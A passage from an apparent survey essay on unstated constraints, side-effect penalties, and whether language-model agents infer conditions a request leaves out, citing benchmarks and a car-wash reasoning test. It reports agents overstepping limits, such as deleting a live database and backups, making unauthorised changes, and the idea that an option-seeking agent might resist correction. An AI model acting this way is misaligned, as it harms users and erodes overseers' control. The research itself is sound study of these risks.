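In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in grid environments with a few objects each. The table's sushi column counts interference, and the other columns count side effects per episode. In the last two environments, boxes stand on the shortest route to the agent's goal, and the side effect is pushing a box to where nobody can retrieve it.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins |
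|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the omelette problem. In the one-box environment, the agent must move the box to reach its goal, which makes the starting state unreachable, so pushing the box into a corner adds no further penalty. In the other environment, the agent can go around the boxes, but collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable, so it pushes the boxes against the walls to get to the coins faster.

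The clean results in the last row come from computing the value of future tasks exactly. With three boxes and three coins, this needed more memory than was available. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. So the method became less reliable in an environment far smaller than an ordinary computer's file system.

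### What researchers have tried with language-model agents

Nobody can list every state of a company's email, calendar and files, so work on language-model agents has kept parts of these ideas, such as undoing actions, without the full calculation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if something fails. POLAR itself works out a sequence of recovery steps before an action happens, so that whoever approves the action can inspect them. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's clean-up phase, except that the clean-up plan is ready early enough to affect whether the action is approved.

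No planner can undo everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which the agent can always roll back by cutting off the end, from changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. An agent can move a file back to its old folder, but it cannot make someone forget an email.

Researchers also still propose penalties relative to a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method in which several evaluators compare each proposed action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works, because too weak a penalty permits unsafe actions and too strong a one "paralyzes the agent".

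*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures this problem in coding agents. It uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user may not notice the damage because the task appears to have succeeded.

The most informative numbers come from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program counts any other change the agent makes as collateral damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on the internal ticket for that outage, the comment counts as collateral damage.

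The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes tasks with an ambiguous request, where the model should have asked and had no goal it could fail to meet. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Across all runs, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

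Like Klassen and McIlraith's definition, the measure takes what the agent changed and subtracts what the task allows. Here, though, someone wrote the allowed changes separately for each task instead of deriving them from the goal. This makes the test precise, but it can count a change such as an extra comment on a ticket as unauthorised even though some offices would welcome it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats the allowed changes as an explicit default that others can audit, not as the correct boundary for every user, and also reports results under more permissive rules. The measure checks only whether a change was authorised and doesn't assess whether it did any harm.

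### When the task calls for change

Weld and Etzioni wrote that the question in making an omelette is how many eggs to break. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but noted that it might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. Changing as little as possible can still work as a default when the goal requires large changes. If every plan breaks at least two eggs, those two don't affect the comparison, and a plan that breaks six still looks worse. Only a measure that counts nothing after the first irreversible act, such as whether the agent can return to its starting state, fails completely.

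The default does worse when the person wants a large change but describes it briefly. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that gives the wrong total for one invoice. The smallest change may be to add a line that prints the right total for that invoice, leaving the underlying error in place. The person wanted the error fixed, which might mean rewriting several files. A rule that penalises every unrequested change favours the worse repair, and the only way to correct this is to tell the agent which changes the request includes.

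Minimizing change also fails to cover constraints that do not concern change. If the agent read the employees' private mail, it would alter no fluents.

A person may leave an outcome unmentioned for reasons other than wanting things to stay as they are. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) models a person who chooses a reward by predicting what the agent will do with it. The person may not mention an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they wrongly think it is impossible. They may also misunderstand how things work. In one example, a supervisor has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, so any reward she would accept as correct sends the agent to the wrong state. In the paper's method, the agent therefore uses the reward to infer what the person expects to happen, then asks about it. When someone is there to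 answer, this looks like a better response to silence than a fixed rule.

There is still a general argument for restraint that doesn't require settling which changes to count. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a designer can convey only a limited amount of information about what they want. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting objective does worse than one that ignores it, but the same imperfect objective becomes useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This kind of restraint limits what the agent is able to do, which is cruder than giving it a preference for small changes.

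### When the true objective comes later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the best reason for a cautious default. They assume that the agent doesn't know the true objective until a person reveals it later, and that it considers a range of objectives possible in the meantime. They compare the agent to a driver who has no passenger yet and parks where a range of likely customers would be easy to reach.

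If the person has a fixed probability *p* of revealing the objective at each step, the best the agent can do while it waits is to act as if its reward in state *s* were

*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) · E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* · E[*V*\*(*s*)]

with a slightly steeper discount on later rewards. The first expectation is the average reward of *s* over the possible objectives. In the second, *V*\*(*s*) is the most that the agent could earn from *s* onwards once it knew the objective, again averaged over the possibilities. An agent that expects to wait about ten steps would use *p* = 0.1.

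The second term rewards the agent for keeping its options open, and it follows from uncertainty about the objective, without assuming that change is bad. On the server, it favours moving the old folder to another disk over deleting it. Both free the space today, but if the owner later says she needs the payroll records, the agent can restore them only if it moved the folder. If she says the folder was rubbish, the agent can delete it then with little extra work.

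Turner and colleagues tested this on two small grids with an agent trained by attainable utility preservation. This 2020 method penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards, compared with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 objectives at random and revealed the true one halfway through each 20-step episode. In the grid where the agent can push a box into a corner, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one on 78% of the objectives. In the grid where the agent can bump into a person, the cautious agent did better on only 49%, and they could not explain the difference.

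They also acknowledge that their theory leaves the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science", and that the range of possible objectives is hard to specify. Another danger is that the options in the formula are the agent's own, so an agent that values being able to pursue many objectives might prevent people from correcting it, or wander so far away that they can't reach it. In a milder example from Klassen and McIlraith, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

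The argument also depends on somebody revealing the objective. As the expected wait grows, *p* falls towards zero, and so does the value the formula gives to keeping options open. The agent can then do no better than maximise the average of the objectives it considered possible at the start. In the server example, the agent has a reason to keep the old folder if the owner will check the next morning, but if the owner never checks, it can only act on its first guess about whether the folder matters.

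## Do unstated constraints multiply as a delegated objective widens?

The owner of the server asked for one thing, 20 GB of free space. Suppose the job goes well, and she follows it with "keep the server healthy" and, some months later, "run the office's IT". It seems natural that she leaves more unsaid each time. Whether this follows from the frame and qualification problems depends on what "more" refers to, because at least four quantities could grow:

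- the number of distinct constraints that she holds and has not expressed
- the number of rules that someone would have to write to express them
- the number of occasions on which the agent could break one
- the harm that a single breach does

The number of constraints, the opportunities to break them, and the harm from breaking them can change independently. A ban on destroying the only copy of anything is one rule, whether it protects ten files or ten million. An agent that deletes files all day has far more chances to break it than an agent that deletes a single file, but the single deletion does more harm if that file is the payroll.

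### Counting actions and fluents

The scope of an objective depends on the actions it permits, the fluents it can affect and the steps it takes. With illustrative figures for the first two, the three jobs look like this:

| Objective | Actions | Fluents | Action-fluent pairs | Fluents the objective does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free 20 GB" | 5 | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| "Keep the server healthy" | 15 | 50 | 750 | 50 |
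| "Run the office's IT" | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |

The narrow request mentions one fluent, free space, and the other two mention none. "Healthy" stands for some mixture of speed, space, temperature and security, and the agent has to decide on the mixture. Wider objectives are often vaguer, so the share of fluents they mention can fall while the total number of fluents rises.

The last job has ten times as many actions as the first and twenty times as many fluents, so it has two hundred times as many action-fluent pairs. McCarthy and Hayes counted such pairs because each might need its own frame axiom. For constraints, the question about each pair is instead whether the owner would object if the action changed the fluent. The wide job has 10,000 such pairs.

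Most of these pairs carry no constraint. The owner does not care, for example, whether restarting the printer changes the order of the print queue. But the number of pairs is not an upper limit on the number of constraints, because a frame axiom concerns one action and one fluent, whereas a constraint may concern a combination of actions. The agent may be allowed to export the staff list and to email files to the printing firm, but not to email the staff list to the printing firm. Five actions form 10 combinations of two, and 50 actions form 1,225. The table therefore shows how much room there is for constraints, and only the owner's wishes determine how many there are.

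The qualification problem provides no way to count unstated constraints. The list of circumstances that would make the owner withdraw the request "free 20 GB" is already endless, so the list for "run the office's IT" cannot be longer. Widening the objective instead changes how many of these exceptions the agent is likely to meet.

### More steps, more chances

Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a qualification that nobody listed, such as a licence that expired that morning. If the steps are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* steps is

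1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Steps | Chance of at least one | Average number met |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |

This growth needs no new qualifications and no new constraints. A single unlisted exception that turns up once in every thousand steps is enough.

Steps in a real job are not independent, and the effect on the figures depends on why. Sometimes the exception is a fixed feature of the office. Suppose one office in 1,000 is under a court order to preserve all its files, so every deletion there breaks the law. The chance of a breach is then 1 in 1,000, whether the job involves ten deletions or a thousand. The average for the thousand-deletion job is still one breach, as in the table, but all thousand breaches would occur in one of the 1,000 offices.

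Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, describes workflows that break an instruction into many dependent parts, so an early ambiguity affects later ones. An agent working in an operating system may overlook an exception in its instructions and repeat the error across many commands. This doesn't change the 63%, which depends only on the chance of a first mishap, but it increases the number of mishaps that follow. If the agent decides at step 40 that the live disk is the backup, every later step that relies on this will be wrong.

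The rate of 1 in 1,000 may also vary. It is probably lower for routine work in a familiar office and higher when the job extends to systems the agent has not seen before.

As the payroll records showed, an agent tends to find out when a qualification fails but not when it breaks a constraint. The same arithmetic applied to constraints therefore counts violations that the agent may never notice.

### The case for slower growth

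People run offices without ten thousand rules, and there are good reasons to think that an agent could too.

Bacchus and colleagues point out that few actions affect any given fluent. An object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, goes for a walk or elects a new prime minister of Canada. If every action changes four fluents, the narrow job has 20 action-fluent pairs in which something changes and the wide job has 200, a tenfold increase that matches the growth in the number of actions. But broad jobs tend to require the actions that change the most. Deleting a log removes one file, whereas replacing the login system alters what every person and program in the office can do. Indirect effects add further pairs, and some objections, such as an objection to reading private mail, are not about changes at all.

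Reiter's successor state axioms suggest a second reduction, this time in the number of rules. With one axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, the narrow job takes 15 axioms and the wide one 250, about 17 times as many. The owner might hope to write her wishes in the same form, listing for each fluent the actions that may change it. For example, she could say that only the monthly payroll run may alter the payroll records. The wide job would then take 200 rules.

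An omission from Reiter's list means that the fluent stays as it was, but someone has to choose what an omission from a list of wishes means. If the agent may do anything the owner left off her list, it may delete a folder she forgot to mention. If it may do only what is on the list, it can't handle anything she didn't foresee, and she gave it a broad job so that she wouldn't have to foresee everything.

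A more promising way to limit the number of constraints is to use standing norms. "Never destroy the only copy of anything" covers the payroll, the contracts and whatever arrives next year. A dozen such norms might cover most of what the owner cares about, and she would hardly need more of them for the office than for the server. I find this reply the most persuasive because it resembles how people manage broad jobs, but norms can conflict. A former employee may ask the company to erase her personal data when the company holds the only copy. The owner must then judge which norm prevails, and a dozen norms form 66 pairs that could require such a judgement. A wide job also affects more people. Klassen and McIlraith remark that the people a change affects often determine whether it counts as good or bad, and the owner's norms may differ from her customers'.

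Stating more rules can also make models follow them less reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), then wrote prompts stating 1, 5, 10 or 19 of them. As the number rose, the models met a smaller share of the stated requirements, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Smaller models declined most. The models dated from 2024, and current ones can presumably follow longer lists, though they probably still have a limit. When requirements were left unstated, models had the most difficulty meeting those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as reminding a traveller about visas, which matters only for trips abroad. A broad job probably has many such requirements, since much of what matters in an office matters only on certain days.

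### Does feedback repair the omissions?

A broad job usually lasts longer, so the owner has more opportunities to correct the agent. If each correction turns an unstated constraint into a stated one, omissions should become rarer over time.

There is some evidence that asking helps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could already complete and deleted one or two pieces of information from each request. Some agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing pieces and answered only questions about them. For one of the paper's three sets of tasks, the table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

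| Model | Full request | One piece missing | Two pieces missing | One missing, may ask | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% | 73.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 76.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% | 63.2% | 66.1% |

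Averaged over the five models, success was about 45 points lower on requests with one omission, and only 11 points lower again on requests with two. When agents could ask questions, a second omission made almost no difference (71% against 73%). The loss therefore did not multiply with the number of omissions, and agents recovered much of it by asking questions. The exact figures call for some caution, because Pu and colleagues chose the requests to obtain a set mix of outcomes, and the requests with one omission were not the same as those with two.

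More importantly, Pu and colleagues left out the omissions that most resemble unstated constraints. In their example, removing the ages from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "find me all users", a complete request for something else. An agent would carry it out without hesitation, so they treated such cases as new tasks and filtered them out. This made sense for testing whether agents notice that a request is incomplete. But "free 20 GB on this server" also looks complete, and nothing in it would lead an agent to ask about the payroll.

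Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept cases of this kind in *AM-Bench*. They wrote 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report, each in a full version and in six versions where the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tools), three times each, for 20,160 runs. A checker recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it met the constraints of the full version, including any the agent had not seen.

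Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked for information or permission with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Finished, if questions had answers | Kept to the constraints, if questions had answers |
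|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | – | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 38.0% | 92.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 30.6% | 92.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 78.8% | 9.4% |

An agent that isn't given a goal usually gets stuck, and in many runs it asks for help. An agent that isn't given the constraints finishes as often as one that is, and it seldom asks because it doesn't notice a problem. Answering the questions it did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

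The contrast between the rows is more informative than the 4.7% itself. Asking questions mainly fixes omissions that interrupt the work, and a missing constraint rarely interrupts it. The 4.7% is not an estimate of how agents behave in ordinary offices, because the tasks give the agent tools that reach protected information or act outside the constraints. A careful person might also have missed some of the prohibitions.

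The owner could still notice a breach and correct the agent afterwards. That would protect the next folder but would not bring back the payroll records. She may also check less as the job grows. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves that many is probably not reading each one closely.

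### How much one breach can cost

Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. The instruction left out only one constraint, to stay within the test copy. The omission did so much harm because the agent also had access to the live system, so harm can grow even if the number of constraints does not.

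Ji and colleagues also tested whether agents become more careful as the stakes rise. They wrote 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether they placed the operation somewhere contained or on a shared live system. The agents could act without asking for confirmation. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. (The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all runs, and its introduction as a share of those in which the agent acted.) Wording that implied higher stakes barely reduced the agents' readiness to act.

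Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model mathematically when an omission from an objective becomes harmful. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, each measured by a number, with higher values better. Her utility *U* is continuous and increases with every attribute. A resource limit, written *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for a state *s*, prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. She gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

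If this process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it is not. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually brings the person down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy and some course of action avoid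 this result.

A case with two attributes shows how it works. Suppose the owner cares about her server's speed *x* and security *y*, which compete for four units of resources, so that *x* + *y* ≤ 4. Her utility is

*U* = (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ)

Each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before, and each further unit lost removes more value than the last. The proxy includes only speed, and at the start all the resources go to security.

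| Speed | Security | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −52.60 |
| 10 | −6 | −401.43 |

At first the robot helps her, since some speed is worth more to her than the last bit of security. Once speed passes two units, she loses more from each further trade than she gains. If security cannot fall below 0, she ends up as well off as she began. If it can fall to −6, she loses heavily, and her loss grows without limit as the floor drops. This harm depends on diminishing returns. If her utility were *x* + *y*, every state that used all four units would be worth 4, and the robot could trade security for speed forever without harming her.

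Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designers put in the proxy, utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting point.

The theorem does not need constraints to multiply, because one omitted attribute is enough. Scope still matters, because an agent that can reach the whole office can push more things further down than an agent confined to one disk, which amounts to lower floors. It also matters whether the objective has an end point. An agent that stops after freeing the 20 GB it was asked to free never gets far down the table. The theorem covers only a robot that pushes its proxy to the limit, as an agent told to "make the server as fast as possible" might. "Keep the server healthy" could be either kind of objective,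 depending on whether the agent stops when the server is healthy enough.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models a designer who can convey only a limited number of bits. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid would do little damage if it acted at random, because even getting a code change accepted takes some skill. To make a highly capable agent safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits. The result covers only fixed objectives that judge outcomes, not ones that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

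### Three ways to limit the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changes to the setup can make an incomplete proxy useful. In one version, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person, if the proxy values its attributes as she does. In the server example, however, all the resources begin in security, so the robot can't do anything. This avoids the loss of 401 but also forgoes the improvement to 1.73. They acknowledge that it is hard to have a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, the same difficulty that penalties for side effects face.

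In another version, the person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might sacrifice a great deal of security for a tiny gain in speed before she next checks. This version therefore assumes an "efficient" robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it uses for the others. Its small steps are sure to help if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. For the server, speed has the highest sensitivity until both attributes reach 2, when she should switch the robot off. She can do so if she checks after every half unit of speed, but if she first checks after eight units, her utility is already −52.60. The robot must therefore change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and it must not obstruct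 her when she intervenes.

Combining the two versions gives the best result. At each interval, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the rest unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, this converges on the best possible state, however many attributes there are. The person never needs to state more than two attributes at once, which is encouraging for wide objectives. But to pick the right two, she has to know how much she currently cares about all the others, and an unstated constraint is often something she has not thought about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that both components are hard to build.

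### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied delegation to people for much longer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, but people normally can't write one. The parties cannot think of everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

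One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties do not mean it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Such exceptions are endless, like the owner's reasons for withdrawing her request.

The parallel gives a reason to doubt that a wider job needs proportionally more stated rules. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that appears in her path, though the contract does not mention vases. Law and custom supply an implied term, and she expects to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed if she ignores that term. Both parties know this when they agree. A contract to run an office's IT can stay fairly short because the same body of norms applies to it too.

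Adding a precise rule can even make a broad job go worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that "get coffee" is at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. In an example from economics, a garage that pays mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to recommend repairs that nobody needs. For the same reason, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores. If an owner adds an uptime target to "run the office's IT", the agent might put off security updates that require a restart.

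Another way to widen an objective is to include more of what the person values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network might also reflect the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, it probably did badly on all these measures, whereas a measure of labelling alone might have shown only a few more errors. Widening the reward this way leaves less out of the objective, even if the system's permitted actions stay the same. But by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, any remaining omission could still be harmful if the system optimized the objective far enough.

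The comparison with contracts is weakest in explaining why the agent should comply. A human carrier has reasons to respect the implied term, but a robot whose reward covers only boxes does not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that an AI system would need some way to consult a community's norms and apply them to a new case. They think building in one set of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer varies with the context. For example, breaking the vase would not matter if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

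### What the two problems entail

None of these experiments widens the objective. Pu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues remove information from tasks of a fixed size, and Ji and colleagues vary the wording while the environment stays the same. A direct test would give one agent the three jobs in the same office and measure separately how many distinct requirements it broke, how many breaches it made per thousand steps, and how much harm each breach did. The experimenters would need a list of everything the owner requires, and they could be less sure that the list was complete as the job widened.

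Because of the frame problem, anyone who describes each pair of an action and a fluent separately needs many more statements as a domain grows. Reiter showed that a better description avoids this, so the problem does not imply that facts about what stays the same must become unmanageable, let alone that constraints must. The qualification problem implies that no finite list of exceptions is complete, even for the narrowest request. If we add the modest assumption that the chance of meeting an unlisted exception never falls below some fixed level above zero, an agent that keeps working will almost certainly meet one.

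The frame and qualification problems only suggest that an owner has more unstated constraints for an office than for a disk. This is plausible because an agent can affect more people and more of their property in an office, but the number of constraints depends on what those people care about and how much of it common norms cover.

Claims about harm need different premises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on attributes that compete for resources, tradeoffs that eventually become harmful, attribute minimums low enough to cause harm, and an agent that does not stop. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example has none of these conditions, and a caller whose line is dead only fails to reach his friend.

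## Do language models supply conditions that a request leaves out?

The server's owner cannot list every exception to her requests, so she relies on the agent to think of the ones that matter. Since February 2026, several researchers have tested whether language models can do this by asking them variations of one question. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

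The question does not mention this condition. A program in the tradition of McCarthy and Hayes could prove that walking fails, whatever the distance, if it were given two premises. The frame axiom is that walking leaves the car where it was, and the qualification is that washing a car works only if the car is at the car wash. A language model has to come up with these premises itself.

The question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that the post's author tried it on four chat assistants with a distance of 50 metres, and all four recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

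### Stating the task first

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026), Jo looked for instructions that would correct the answer. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

| System prompt | Answers that recommended driving, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
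| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR steps | 17 |
| Role, STAR steps and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and some background to the trip | 20 |

STAR is a formula for answering job interview questions. It requires the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. These steps contain no information about cars, yet they improved the model's answers far more than facts about the user did. When the model was told, among other things, that she was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it still recommended walking in most trials.

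Jo attributes the difference to the order in which a model writes. Each word depends on the words before it, so a model that has just written that the task is to get the car to the car wash will probably go on to recommend driving. In all 17 correct answers with the role and STAR steps, the task line was about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because Jo did not set the task line independently, and the line may only reflect a choice the model was going to make anyway.

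After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model then corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials with no system prompt, and in all 20 with only the role. Jo acknowledges that this question is leading, but the corrections suggest that the model could use the condition once something drew attention to it.

Eleven days after that paper, Jo (2026) reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that the improvement did not carry over to a real product. This was Jo's coaching tool for job interviews, whose system prompt has more than 60 lines about style, length and the use of figures. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in all 100 trials with the original ten-line prompt. With the same STAR steps inside the tool's long prompt, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one job applicant's profile and in six of 20 for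 another's.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to begin with its conclusion. One response outside the counted trials began with "Walk", worked through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

Jo did not test whether removing those instructions improved the answers, so the cause could be something else in the long prompt. That prompt also has the model play a candidate in a job interview, where a question about a car wash is out of place. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it is unclear how much the ten lines helped the newer model.

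Jo worked alone and tested one question on two models from one company. The gap between 0 and 17 correct answers out of 20 is too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold for other questions. Jo also never asked a version in which walking is the right answer, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well.

### Does the condition decide the answer?

Li and colleagues measured how strongly a model leans towards walking or driving, and how this changes with distance. They used seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection. For a distance *d*, their score is

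*s*(*d*) = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means that the model is about ten times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". The score was computed at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should determine the answer.

The score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for the coffee shop, and was lower by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car decided the answer, the car wash score should be negative at every distance and should not vary with distance.

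| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it favours driving to coffee | First distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
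| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing to walk 10 metres are about 4,400 to 1 when the trip is for coffee and about 130 to 1 when it is to a car wash. The change of purpose cuts the odds more than thirtyfold, but they would have to fall much further to change the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B favours driving to the car wash at every distance, but Li and colleagues argue that it treats the condition no differently from the other models. Its score also falls with distance, though it starts low because the model has little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Another of their tests supports this reading, as the model answered only 31.7% correctly on a wider set of questions in which some object has to be at the destination, the second-worst result of 14 models.

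These scores probably understate how well the models do in use. Li and colleagues forced an immediate one-word answer, whereas many current models reason at length before they reply. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, an answer it would presumably not give if it reasoned even briefly first. The curves are best read as initial leanings, which the text a model writes before answering can sometimes override, as it did in Jo's trials with the STAR steps.

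The wider set has 142 questions with a hidden condition, and Li and colleagues asked the 14 models each one ten times. The conditions include a shop that is closed, a service the place does not offer, and an object too heavy for the proposed means of transport. The models answered 84.2% correctly on average. On questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, they answered 61.5% correctly, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the detail suggesting the wrong answer became weaker.

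### Applying conditions that are absent

A model could answer all of those questions correctly by always choosing the more cautious option. To distinguish this from noticing the condition, Li and colleagues wrote questions in pairs. In one version the hidden condition applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. In another pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with a portable one.

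They kept 100 pairs for which at least four out of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version. In July 2026 they put both versions to ten models, seven times each. If *p*_A is how often a model takes the cautious option when the condition applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the condition is absent, its selectivity is

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model that always gets both versions right scores 1. One that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0.

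| Model | Missed a condition that applied | Applied a condition that was absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% | 0.826 |
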